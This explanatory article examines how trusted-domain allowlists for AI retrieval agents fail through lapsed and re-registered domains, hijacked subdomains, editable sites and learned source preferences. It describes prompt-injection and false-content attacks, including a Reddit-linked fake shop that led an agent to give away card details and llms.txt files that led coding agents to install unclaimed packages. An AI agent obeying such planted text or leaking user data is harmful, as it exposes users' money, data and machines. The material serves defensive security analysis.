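# How trusted-domain lists fail through expired domains and editable reference pages

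## What a trusted-domain list checks and what it takes on trust

A retrieval agent is an AI system that searches for and reads web pages, then uses them to answer a question or take an action. Anyone can publish a web page, so developers often restrict these agents to sites they consider reliable. They usually do this with a trusted-domain allowlist, which lists the domains (such as who.int or cdc.gov) whose pages the agent may read or is instructed to believe.

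A domain name is an address that its owner holds for as long as the registration lasts. The owner, the authors and the text at that address can all change while the name stays the same. Someone who adds a domain to a list has usually looked at the publisher and a handful of pages, but the list records only the name.

### From query to answer

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a search agent that works in a loop. After a user submits a task, the agent at each step either sends queries to a search engine or stops and writes its answer. Each query returns a ranked list of results, each with a web address (URL), a title, a snippet (the short summary that search engines print under the title) and, where available, text extracted from the page. The agent can use what it has read to search again, and it writes the answer from everything it has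 gathered.

Commercial tools add a step for opening pages. OpenAI lets its reasoning models search the web, open pages, and search within them. Anthropic uses two separate tools. According to its *Web search tool* documentation, the Claude model decides when to search, Anthropic's servers run the searches, and the model then gives an answer that cites its sources. The second tool, documented in *Web fetch tool*, retrieves the full text at a single URL, which must already have appeared in the conversation. The text may come from a cache, so the agent does not always see the latest version.

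A domain list can apply to search results, page fetches, or both. In versions of the Claude Desktop app that run on another company's servers, Anthropic restricts fetching with a network allowlist, while search depends on the company hosting the model. An agent set up that way could presumably see the title and snippet of a page it isn't allowed to open. So far, snippets alone look like a weak route for an attacker. When Chen and colleagues planted a false recommendation in the snippet and left the page neutral, the 13 models they tested passed it on in about 1% of cases.

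### What goes into a list

OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. Developers leave off the "https://" prefix, and each entry also covers the domain's subdomains. The company's sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. It blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

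Anthropic's *Server tools* guide gives more detailed rules. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, but an entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain. A request can include an allowed list or a blocked list, but not both. For searches, an entry can include a path, so example.com/blog admits only addresses under that path. The fetch tool checks only the domain, and an entry with a path never matches anything it tries to fetch.

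A trusted-domain list works by matching strings. Anthropic warns developers that a domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to amazon.com but be a different domain. An entry has no field for the owner's name, the date of the review, or what the pages contained at the time. The matching may also let through domains it should exclude. In the OpenAI developer forum post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reports finding blocked domains among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. That count concerns blocked lists, not trusted ones. The larger gap is that even a filter that matched perfectly would not detect a change in a domain's owner or content after the review.

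### The check and its three conditions

Call the list L. At reading time the agent, or the software around it, takes the host from the page's URL (the part that names the server, such as en.wikipedia.org) and tests whether L contains that host or a parent domain of it. If L does, the page passes. Nothing else enters into the test. A pass makes the page safe to rely on if three things hold:

- **(a)** the owner of the domain is the one the reviewer assessed;
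- **(b)** the owner controls all the text on the page;
- **(c)** this reader gets the content the reviewer saw.

Both (a) and (b) are needed because reviewers do not read whole sites, and live sites add pages every day. For a page that is still word for word what the reviewer approved, (c) is enough, whoever owns the page now. Trust in anything the reviewer never opened depends on the same careful owner still being there (a) and still deciding what appears (b). Even when all three hold, the check only carries forward the reviewer's judgement, including any mistakes.

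Condition (a) fails when a domain's registration lapses and someone else takes the name, although the old owner's links and reputation stay attached to the address. Condition (b) fails from the day the domain is listed if the public can write on its pages, as on Wikipedia or Reddit. Condition (c) fails when a server shows the reviewer one page and the agent another, or when the page changes between their visits. Researchers call this split-view poisoning when it is done maliciously. A new owner who replaces the old pages breaks both (a) and (c), and a vandal who rewrites part of an encyclopedia article after the review can break (c) because (b) has already failed. Read strictly, (c) also fails whenever an honest publisher updates a page.

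In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for browsing agents and openly assume that the site's owner is honest. They treat as untrusted any content the owner cannot vouch for, such as customer reviews or listings pulled in from elsewhere. So they assume something close to (a) and design for the failure of (b). To justify trusting the owner, they argue that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with strong reasons to protect their own content. They also suggest using the method with an allowlist that the browser or the user maintains. The argument is fair for busy sites at a given time, but it is weaker for the small specialist sites that a careful researcher's list would also contain, and it does not address what happens when an owner leaves.

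### One entry, many authors

A domain is a coarse unit of trust. An entry for reddit.com admits every community on Reddit and every person who posts there.

Cloud hosting makes the problem worse, because the entry looks like a single reputable company. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises vulnerability reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In one, the list of domains from which ChatGPT would display images included a Microsoft domain where any customer can open a storage area and log the requests that reach it. In another, the suggested list of common software sources for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, included a Microsoft domain on which, by Willison's account, anyone can run a server. Both entries let in Microsoft's customers, though whoever wrote them presumably had Microsoft itself in mind.

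Narrower entries help on some sites. A subdomain entry works where the host gives each customer a subdomain. A path entry works where each author has a path, but among Anthropic's tools, only search supports path entries. Neither helps with a Wikipedia article, where many people write at the same URL.

### Reading and sending

Rehberger's ChatGPT case is about data getting out, which is a different danger from false information getting in. A list that limits where an agent may send data depends on who receives the request, while a list of sources to read depends on whether the returned text is reliable. The two are easy to confuse because fetching a page both sends a request and returns text. The site logs the requested URL, so an attacker who gets an agent to request a URL containing private data can read that data in the log. Anthropic recommends an allowed list for its fetch tool as a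 precaution against this.

A site can belong on a list of domains that are safe to send requests to, but not on a list of domains whose content can be trusted. A request to Wikipedia discloses little because only the site's operator sees the log, but a stranger may have written the returned text an hour earlier.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why lists of trusted sites fall short even for limiting where an agent sends data. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. OpenAI instead checks whether an independent crawl of the public web has already recorded the exact URL, reasoning that an address public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI adds that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy. This design implies that a URL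 the crawler recorded years ago would pass today, regardless of who now controls the domain.

### Trust without a list

Many agents have no trusted-domain list but still favour some sites over others. They acquire this habit, called learned trust, in training, and recent measurements show that it depends largely on a site's address.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agent models through web searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They defined a result's source as its registrable domain, the part of the address that its owner registers, such as booking.com. When they compared results that met the same requirements of the user's request and appeared at the same position in the list, every model preferred some sources and avoided others. This preference could outweigh quality. They also looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement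 fewer than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. The agent chose the worse result a median of 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better one came from a source the model tended to avoid. The figure was 2% when the sources were reversed, and 19% when the model neither preferred nor avoided either source.

Preferred sites might have better pages in ways the researchers did not score, so Song and colleagues also swapped the source labels. Every model selected the same title and text more often under a preferred source's address, in every domain of search, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. In another test, they hid all signs of the source and then restored them in stages. For nine of eleven models, showing the URL alone produced over 80% of the total effect.

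Their training experiment suggests where the habit comes from. They trained three small models on pairs of products in which the better product carried an invented shop's name 80% of the time. When choosing between equally good products, the models picked that shop about half the time before training and 70% to 75% of the time afterwards. If ordinary training works similarly, a model's trust in a site reflects what the site offered when developers gathered the data, and nobody can remove that trust the way they could delete a site from a list.

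Instructions do not reliably remove this learned trust either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on articles and product descriptions that had the same meaning but different source names. Several models strongly and consistently preferred certain sources, and prompts to disregard the source were largely ineffective. A web address generally had the same effect as the brand name if it resembled that name. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources and found that 13 open-weight models broadly ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the order, so learned trust is also less stable than a written list.

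### A link by way of Reddit

Learned trust can lead an agent to disclose private data, as Li, Zhou and colleagues showed in February 2025 in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They built a website for a refrigerator that does not exist, with a form asking for card details, and linked to it from Reddit posts. They gave Anthropic's Computer Use agent private details to protect. The agent gave up sensitive information such as card numbers and addresses in all 10 trials where it reached the site through a Reddit post, but the attack failed in all 10 trials where the researchers gave it the same link directly.

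Ten trials on each side are few, but a split of ten to nothing is very unlikely to be chance. The cause is less certain. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit trust in established platforms, but the Reddit post also contained instructions to visit the site and complete the request there, and the direct link came without that post. They do not report a third arm with the same post on an unknown website, which would have separated the effect of the platform's reputation from that of the instructions. They also tested only one agent, from early 2025.

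Later work makes their reading more plausible. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports that web agents readily accept forged official cues without verifying them, and that attacks posing as a trusted body succeeded about 76% of the time on average. The label swap by Song and colleagues is cleaner evidence because it changed only the displayed source.

An explicit list, enforced on every fetch, would have stopped the Reddit attack at the second step because the fake shop would not have been on the list. It would not have protected against a false claim in the Reddit post itself.

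### The attacker who cannot touch Wikipedia

Newer models vary widely in how easily such cues sway them. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on 44 queries about health, finance, law and consumer technology, inserting fabricated pages into real search results. Across all their methods, the attacks' success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. A single page made to look institutional, with a plausible address and invented credentials, succeeded 14% of the time on average.

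Those figures rest on a stated threat model, in which the attacker can publish pages on the open web and get them into the results for the relevant queries. The attacker cannot alter the search engine's ranking, see the agent's instructions, or control "high-authority real domains", such as .gov, .edu and Wikipedia in Chen and colleagues' examples. The restriction makes sense for their purpose because it isolates what an outsider can do with new pages alone. It also means that their attackers had to imitate a reputable address and could not use a real one. An attacker with a real one would probably do better, given how much the address alone changed the choices in the label swap.

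Wikipedia is an odd member of that group because it invites the public to edit its articles. The researchers end their examples with "etc.", which presumably includes many respected domains whose owners could one day let the registration lapse.

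## How an expired domain passes to a new owner with its reputation

A domain's holder leases the name from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy, usually for a year or more. The registrar records the name with a registry, which keeps the master list of every name under one ending, such as .com or .org. If the holder stops paying, the name goes back on sale within a few months.

### From missed renewal to new owner

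ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system (DNS), sets minimum rules for generic top-level domains, which are endings such as .com and .net that do not belong to a country. Its *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires a registrar to send the holder at least two reminders before a registration expires, about a month and about a week ahead, and another within five days afterwards. The registrar may delete the registration any time after expiry, but must first interrupt its DNS, which takes the old website offline. If the registrar waits more than a week to delete, the interruption must last at least eight days.

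Deletion starts a 30-day redemption period, during which the former holder can still recover the name, typically at a higher price. According to *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), there is usually a grace period of 30 to 45 days before deletion and five days of "pending delete" after redemption. Then anyone may register the name. The whole process can take about 80 days. Countries set their own rules for endings such as .uk and .de, and these vary widely.

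*Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) mentions that renewal reminders can fail because of neglect, inaccurate contact details, or contact addresses hosted on the expiring domain itself, which stop working when it does. The outage after expiry alerts some owners in time to renew. The makers of the image editor GIMP failed to renew gimp.org, but users reported the site down and the project got the name back during the grace period. Closed projects and sites with few visitors have less protection because an outage is less likely to be noticed. Even Infoblox, a DNS security company, admits in *Drop Something?* (2026) that it lost an internal domain through a missed renewal, and the new owner wanted $40,000 for it.

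A desirable name may be available for less than a second. Specialist services track names approaching deletion and send registration requests the moment the registry releases them, a practice called dropcatching. Customers place backorders, and if several want the same name, the service auctions it. Some registrars auction expired names before deleting them. A name sold this way typically keeps its original creation date, Infoblox notes, so a check of registration dates would miss the sale.

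### What comes with the name

Lever and colleagues coined the term "residual trust" for the reputation that a domain earned under earlier owners and that automatically passes to the next one. Links on other sites, bookmarks and search rankings keep sending visitors to the domain. It stays on lists of approved sites because the people who maintain them rarely learn that it has changed hands. Programs keep requesting updates or data from it. Mail to the old staff now reaches the new owner, and according to SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable*, this can include password resets for the old owner's accounts elsewhere.

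The new owner does not get the old site's files, its server's IP address, or the private key for its encryption certificate. A domain that was deleted before being registered again also gets a new creation date. A visitor would notice few of these changes. Anyone can copy the old pages from a web archive, and the new owner can get a new certificate, so the padlock still appears in the browser's address bar. For the most common kind of certificate, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain.

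A bad reputation also passes to a domain's new owner. In 2013 the promoters of *Unstoppable*, a Christian film, bought a domain that an earlier owner had used for spam. Facebook's spam filter blocked the domain, and the film's producer and fans accused Facebook of censorship.

### How many names change hands

In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day in generic top-level domains, nearly 20% of all new registrations there. Including country-code domains, the average was around 65,000. The company records every domain it sees and counts a re-registration when a known name appears with a new creation date. It therefore misses names that changed hands before deletion, and it has less data for countries whose registries do not publish creation dates.

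Muzammil and colleagues, some of whom work at Infoblox, found a similar number a year earlier. Their system reads a frequently updated feed of WHOIS records, the public registration data for domains, and looks for an older creation date under the same name. Between 11 July and 12 August 2025, it identified 1.5 million re-registrations, about 46,600 a day.

The two daily counts of re-registrations agree, but the percentages differ. Muzammil and colleagues put re-registrations at about 1% of 144.6 million new registrations. That total works out to 4.5 million registrations a day, whereas Infoblox's figures imply about 250,000 a day in the generic endings. The larger total presumably includes many records that were not new registrations, so the daily counts of re-registrations look more reliable than the 1%.

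Most of these names were probably never on any list of good sources. More than half of those in the 2025 sample dated from 2023 or later. Infoblox could not reliably tell how many buyers wanted a name for active use and how many were holding it for resale.

### How many go bad

Lever and colleagues compared 179 million generic domains that expired between November 2008 and July 2015 with eight public blacklists, which together named 320,009 domains. They used the dates to separate domains abused before expiry from those blacklisted only afterwards. The second group had 27,758 domains, or 8.7% of the blacklisted domains. Another comparison, with domains that malware had contacted, gave 238,279 domains. The researchers treat that contact as a sign of abuse, not proof, because malware may also contact harmless sites.

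The 8.7% is the share of blacklisted domains that had expired first, not the chance that an expired domain turns malicious. Those 27,758 domains are less than 0.02% of all expired names, though many expired names may never have found a second owner, and public blacklists miss a good deal of abuse. The average gap between expiry and abuse was 692 days, so a name that looked harmless a year after its sale was not necessarily safe. About a hundred of the blacklisted names were among the 10,000 most popular sites on the web on the day they were listed.

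Muzammil and colleagues focused on the roughly 66,000 of their 1.5 million re-registered names that Infoblox's business customers had looked up. Existing threat records covered 43,000 of those. For most of the rest, the researchers fetched the page and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score how dangerous it looked. They gave that score, a screenshot and features of the page's code to a classifier trained on 2,000 sites that a security professional had labelled by hand. In testing, 95% of the sites the classifier flagged were malicious, and it caught 95% of the malicious sites.

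Of the 66,000 names, 9,171 (13.9%) were malicious. Of the 3,841 that only the new system detected, 3,039 were gambling sites. One had belonged to a golf club since 1998, another had carried programming tutorials, and a third had been the official site of an academic conference. Nobody classified the other 1.4 million or so names, because no customer had looked them up.

A casino is easy to recognise, and the blacklists and the classifier both look for content such as malware, fraud and gambling. If a buyer restored an old health site and changed a few of its facts, both studies would probably classify the site as harmless, so they provide little evidence of how often that happens.

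### Who still comes to the old address

*Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) measured how much traffic an ordinary buyer inherits, using 201 expired domains bought for the study. The researchers avoided the names dropcatchers were competing for and chose from those left over, mostly requiring at least a million recorded DNS lookups before expiry. The domains cost $1,464.64 in total, an average of $7.29 each.

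Any server on the internet attracts automated scanners, whether or not anyone trusts its domain. The researchers therefore ran 52 placebo servers, set up in the same way but with no domain attached. Anything that contacted a placebo had to be scanning, so the researchers marked its IP address as a bot wherever else it appeared. They also identified bots using hidden links that only a bot would follow and public lists of suspicious addresses.

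Over four months in 2019, the domains received 651 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. At least half of the addresses in the web traffic belonged to people or programs that apparently still expected the old site. But a few domains received nearly all of this traffic. Such visitors made up more than 1% of the total at only 7% of the domains, and one former file-sharing service accounted for 2.5 million IP addresses. The domains were also chosen for their past traffic, so a typical expired domain would receive less.

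How long the traffic lasted seemed to depend on whether people or software sent it. Visits to a former sports news site died away within a month. Requests to a service that had collected usage statistics from university computer labs held steady, because the software making them still had the old address built in. So and colleagues report only a handful of such cases, but an entry in a trusted-domain list is more like the lab software than the sports fans, because it stays until somebody removes it.

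Some buyers pay far more than $7.29 for an expired domain. Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* (2026) describes a group, which the company calls Sable Squirrel, that controls more than 10,000 domains and uses them for pirated football streams and gambling promotions. Infoblox found prices for about 160 of the expired names the group had bought, which totaled over $430,000, or roughly $2,700 each. The $7 million in the title is extrapolated from those prices and depends on the 160 names being typical. A new name costs only a few dollars, so the group is presumably paying for an old name's links, traffic and age. Previous owners included press outlets, charities, government campaigns and academic institutions, and the median time from purchase to first use was about five days.

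### What the old owner keeps

The previous holder of a domain may also keep a valid certificate for it. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has an encrypted connection to whoever controls a name, and it stays valid until its expiry date, even if the domain lapses first. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026, then checked daily whether servers were still presenting those whose domain registrations had ended. More than 192,000 were still in use months later. About 7,300 remained in use after someone had registered the name again, for a median of 49 days. Issuers had revoked only 4.3% of the certificates that outlived their domains.

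These numbers provide little evidence about established sites that lapse, because the sample contained only new domains. Two-fifths of the certificates in question belonged to domains that disappeared within five days of registration, which suggests throwaway names or takedowns for abuse. The danger is also the reverse of residual trust, since the former holder can pose as the new one, but only by somehow directing visitors to the old server.

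### Lists that kept the old address

A trusted-domain list relies on a check that somebody makes once. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also measured how often such checks become outdated in Maven Central, a public store of Java software. Publishers claim a section of the store by proving they control the matching domain, and Maven Central does not repeat the test. By March 2026, 4,842 of 31,853 sections (15.2%) relied on a domain registration that had since ended. Most of the lapses came around anniversaries of the original registration, as one would expect if owners had not renewed.

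The oldest group of publishers, from 2009 to 2012, had kept their domains much longer than the others, perhaps because many were institutions. A list of national health agencies would probably decay more slowly than Maven Central, but one with many small specialist sites might not.

Many users of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had added debian-multimedia.org, an unofficial source of media software, to the list from which their computers fetched updates. The site's operator later moved to another domain at the request of Debian's maintainers, and the old one expired and was registered by a stranger. According to Lever and colleagues, the new owner could then have offered updates, even for the core of the system, to anyone who ignored warnings about missing signatures. They report no malicious update, but Debian had to ask users to delete the entry by hand.

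Academic publishing supplies a case in which the lists were professional ones and buyers did exploit them. Researchers use large indexes such as Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science to tell real journals from fake ones, and the indexes record each journal's homepage. Abalkina, in *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (2023), describes what happened when the homepages lapsed:

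- The domain of the *Russian Law Journal* expired at the end of 2022, and by January 2023 it carried an imitation of the journal. Clarivate's Master Journal List still linked to it.
- The domain of the *Journal of Academic Leadership* was on sale for $3,000 in December 2021. By March 2022 it had a buyer, and it went on to host a fake journal. Scopus had the link and later removed it.
- A fraudulent publisher registered the lapsed domain of *Lampyrid* and built a copy of the journal's site. Clarivate's link led there too.

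These publishers charge authors for publication, and the fraud works because even a cautious author who looks the journal up in an index follows the index's own link to the fake. The indexers had assessed the domain's original owner (condition (a) above) but were now vouching for the new one.

Web of Science indexed 59 papers under the *Russian Law Journal*'s name for 2022 and 2023, although the genuine journal had stopped publishing in 2021. Abalkina says only that these papers potentially came from the hijackers. The domain did not lapse until the end of 2022, so any papers indexed before then must have come by another route, and the domain's takeover may explain only part of the 59.

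In 2015 the journalist John Bohannon found that fraudulent publishers were taking over the lapsed domains of journals indexed in Web of Science. The method still worked on curated indexes in 2023. Journals that have closed are particularly exposed, because their domains will eventually lapse and there may be no editor left to complain.

### When the main domain never lapses

An organisation can keep renewing its domain and still lose control of part of it. Suppose it hosts a campaign site at promo.example.com with a cloud company. It picks a name for the site on the cloud company's own domain and creates a DNS record that points promo.example.com to that name. When the campaign ends, it deletes the site but forgets to delete the DNS record. The name on the cloud platform is now free, so an attacker can open an account there, claim the name, and control everything visitors see at promo.example.com.

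Several research teams had already shown that this was possible. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) looked for attackers who had done it. The researchers began in January 2020 with 1.5 million cloud-hosted addresses belonging to large companies, governments, universities and popular websites, and were monitoring 3.1 million three years later. Each week they saved each site's front page and site map. Because owners often change their own pages, a change alone did not prove an attack. The researchers therefore looked for groups of unrelated sites that had changed in the same way at about the same time, inspected them by hand, and used their common features as signatures to find more.

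Researchers found 20,904 hijacks, a third of which lasted more than 65 days. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Three-quarters of the abuse was search manipulation. In the early cases, the front page displayed a maintenance notice, while thousands of other pages on the site exploited the organisation's standing with search engines. The true number of hijacks is probably higher, because the method relies on patterns repeated across a campaign and would miss a lone attacker who put up one plausible page.

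For a trusted-domain list, a captured subdomain is in some ways worse than an expired domain. An entry for the main domain also admits its subdomains, so the attacker's page would pass. It would also pass a check of the registration date, because the registration is unchanged and still belongs to the right organisation. Condition (b) fails because the owner no longer controls all the text.

An expired domain can also affect other sites that depend on it. In 2012 Benedictine University in the United States still held ben.edu, but some of the servers that answered DNS lookups for it were on an outside provider's domain, which had expired. A search-marketing company bought that domain and directed every lookup those servers received to an advertising page. Lever and colleagues found that the fault was intermittent. The university's other DNS servers still gave the right answer, so visitors reached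 either the university's site or the advertisements, depending on which server responded.

Material that a page loads from other domains is another weak point. Infoblox describes a domain that had delivered content for a marketing service and expired after a larger company bought the start-up behind it. Major news sites left links to it embedded in their pages for years, although the links returned nothing. In February 2026 a criminal group registered the domain and began sending the news sites' visitors to malware, even though the news sites' own domains had never changed hands.

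## What retrieval agents do when a known site has a new owner

An agent that relies on search rankings can read a new owner's text at the old owner's address. Most of the evidence comes from security companies and marketers. They have mainly counted how often chatbots and agents come across such addresses, and few have studied what the agents do next.

### From search result to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent about an error message, and a high-ranking result is a question-and-answer site whose domain has lapsed. Antipov (2026) explains in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* that when Anthropic's Claude fetches a page, a language model summarises it before the agent reads it.

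While nobody owns an expired domain, its name leads to no server, so an agent's request for a page there fails. The agent then has only the search listing to go on and will probably try another result. Once someone registers the domain, the request returns whatever the new owner has put there, unless the tool is still using a cached copy of the old page. Search indexes can be slow to reflect the change, so the agent may choose the page from a listing that describes the old site and then read the new owner's content.

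An ordinary search or fetch does not identify a site's owner. To find out, the agent would have to look up the registration record separately. The user would also have trouble noticing a new owner. Lagonsin (2026) points out in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* that when a tool returns a summary instead of the page, people can see little of what the agent took from the page.

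### False statements and planted instructions

A new owner can publish a false statement, such as a wrong drug dose, which the agent repeats in its answer. The owner can also write an instruction to the agent, such as an order to run a command, which the agent obeys. In this second attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the agent treats the page's text as if it came from the user instead of only reading it.

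Defences against planted instructions do little against false statements. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in web pages, or screen pages for them, but a wrong drug dose contains no instructions and looks just like a correct one. The agent needs a second source or some knowledge of the subject to catch the error.

How much damage either can do depends on the tools and accounts the user has given the agent. Antipov writes that if the agent only retells what it finds, the result may be a distorted answer. If it can run commands in a terminal, a successful injection could run an attacker's code on the user's machine. An agent with the user's card details can give them away, as Anthropic's Computer Use agent did in Li and colleagues' refrigerator experiment.

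A false claim also does more harm when an agent has permission to act on it, because someone who only reads a summary of an offer can still refuse it. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine AI models, sent Christmas shopping 6,156 times, bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases. Only Claude Opus never did. The test used bogus offers rather than lapsed domains, but an agent that believed the prices on a shop's captured domain could make the same mistake.

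Attackers already plant instructions for agents on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. This finding does not show that attackers have combined the method with lapsed domains.

### An arts charity's domain and a casino list

In the clearest real cases of captured domains appearing in AI answers, the sites carried misleading content but no planted instructions. In 2025 James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos and checked the sources it cited. One was the former domain of a defunct arts charity. According to TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names*, the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had all linked to the charity's site, and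 the domain was now promoting gambling. Another source was the former site of a youth coalition affiliated with the United Nations. The only outside link in its list of casinos led to another repurposed domain.

Brockbank writes on Digitaloft's site that he found many such lists on expired domains. His examples don't show how common these lists are, because he was looking for them and, as Search Engine Journal notes, was testing on his own rather than running a formal study.

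It is also unclear why ChatGPT chose these pages. TechRadar attributes it to the domains' old reputation and to a preference for recent content. Separating the two would require publishing the same list on a new domain and checking whether ChatGPT cited it as often. ChatGPT also used the charity's page to answer a question about casinos, a mismatch that was easy to notice. If the buyer had restored the arts site and altered a few facts, the result would have been much harder to spot.

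### Web Hole

In October 2026 the security company AIR Security published a study of domains that anyone could buy and that search engines still returned to agents. The company called the attack "Web Hole". Its researchers wrote about 2,000 queries that an assistant might send during ordinary work and checked roughly 6,500 sites connected with the results. They found that 36 of the sites, or about 0.55%, had unregistered domains.

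The company sees two ways for an attacker to get harmful text into search results. One is to build a site, wait for it to rank well, and then change its content. The other, easier way is to buy a dead site that already ranks well.

Nobody owned the 36 domains, so an attacker could have bought them, but nobody was using them to deceive agents. Antipov notes that AIR presented no evidence of mass hacking by this route. The count excludes any domain that a malicious buyer had already registered. It also doesn't measure how often agents would have opened the 36 sites, and a result at the bottom of a list poses less danger than one at the top.

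AIR advertises a product and scanners for agents alongside its research posts, such as *Plugin4Shell*, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its central finding is still easy to believe, because it requires only that search indexes lag behind domain registrations. Earlier studies of expired domains give ample reason to expect that lag.

One of the names AIR published was thestackoverflow.com, which resembles the address of Stack Overflow, a popular question-and-answer site for programmers. A careful developer would list stackoverflow.com, and a correct string match would then reject the longer name. The study therefore applies mainly to agents that have no list and rely on search rankings and learned trust. The resemblance may itself help an attacker deceive these agents, since brand-like addresses swayed the models that Khan and colleagues tested.

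AIR followed up in November with a larger test, described in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026). The company derived 4,719 queries from recorded sessions of coding agents repairing real software and sent each query to eight search APIs, the services through which software runs web searches. Content already known to be malicious appeared in 534 searches, about 1.4% of all searches, and every service returned some. Re-registered domains are one of six kinds of attack that AIR distinguishes, but Faisal gives no separate figure for them, so most of the 534 may have had nothing to do with a change of owner.

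### Shops that have closed

Some customers keep looking for a shop after it closes. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it, leaving it without an official website. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver then found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to copies of the retailer's site that took payment and delivered nothing.

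The fraudsters used new domains containing the retailer's name, not its old address. They exploited the brand's reputation and the absence of a real site to compete with. The retailer doesn't need to have closed, because Ask Silver found a fake version of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that is still trading. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the model's data. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found the clones through an ordinary web search.

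Ask Silver's examples do not show how common the problem is. Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits, tried to measure it in September 2026 by asking three chatbots where to buy 151 brands. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, gives the total as 6,795 answers over two rounds. The share containing at least one risky site was:

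| Chatbot | Answers with a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Podqi's rates combine abandoned domains with sites that impersonate brands and sellers of suspected counterfeits. They also include answers in which the chatbot mentioned a site only to warn against it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. About 9% of all answers contained such a site, so roughly one in 20 of all answers recommended one.

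Answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery were the most likely to contain risky addresses, and 16% of them did. Some brands had no regional site, but the chatbot supplied one anyway. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, perhaps because the real sites of well-known brands are harder to displace from search results.

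The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, so the chatbots' figures may already be out of date. Podqi also used prepared questions, and its results do not show how many people followed a link or lost money. If a fraudster later registers one of the abandoned domains in its count, a chatbot that recommends that address today may then send shoppers to the fraudster.

### When a trusted site names an unowned one

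An agent can reach a stranger's domain or software by following a trusted company's instructions. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, which helps AI agents navigate the site and its documentation. Companies use these files most heavily for software, and coding agents take installation commands from them.

In August 2026 researchers at an Israeli start-up examined 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Schneier (2026) summarises the results in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. The domains held 8,265 llms.txt files and longer versions of them. Of these, 120 named at least one domain or software package that nobody had registered. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so this affected about 1.9% of the sites.

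A package is a bundle of code that programmers download by name from a public registry. As with a domain, anyone can claim an unclaimed name. The researchers registered a handful of the missing names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when a computer ran them. Within an hour, they received a response from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and start-ups.

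The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. This is stronger evidence than Web Hole, because real agents on corporate machines installed software from a stranger. Such a record would not necessarily identify the document that had suggested the installation, so some agents may have found the same command elsewhere.

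*We Analyzed 137K Sites*, a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, reports that 97% of the llms.txt files on the 137,000 domains it covered received no traffic in May 2026. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the second most frequent visitor among named AI tools. The danger probably lies in the few files that coding agents do consult, which likely include the documentation of large technology firms.

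The missing names may have come from human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes or text that an AI model made up, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. A name that nobody ever owned has no reputation of its own, but the agent trusts it because the vendor's file recommends it. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said, "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth".

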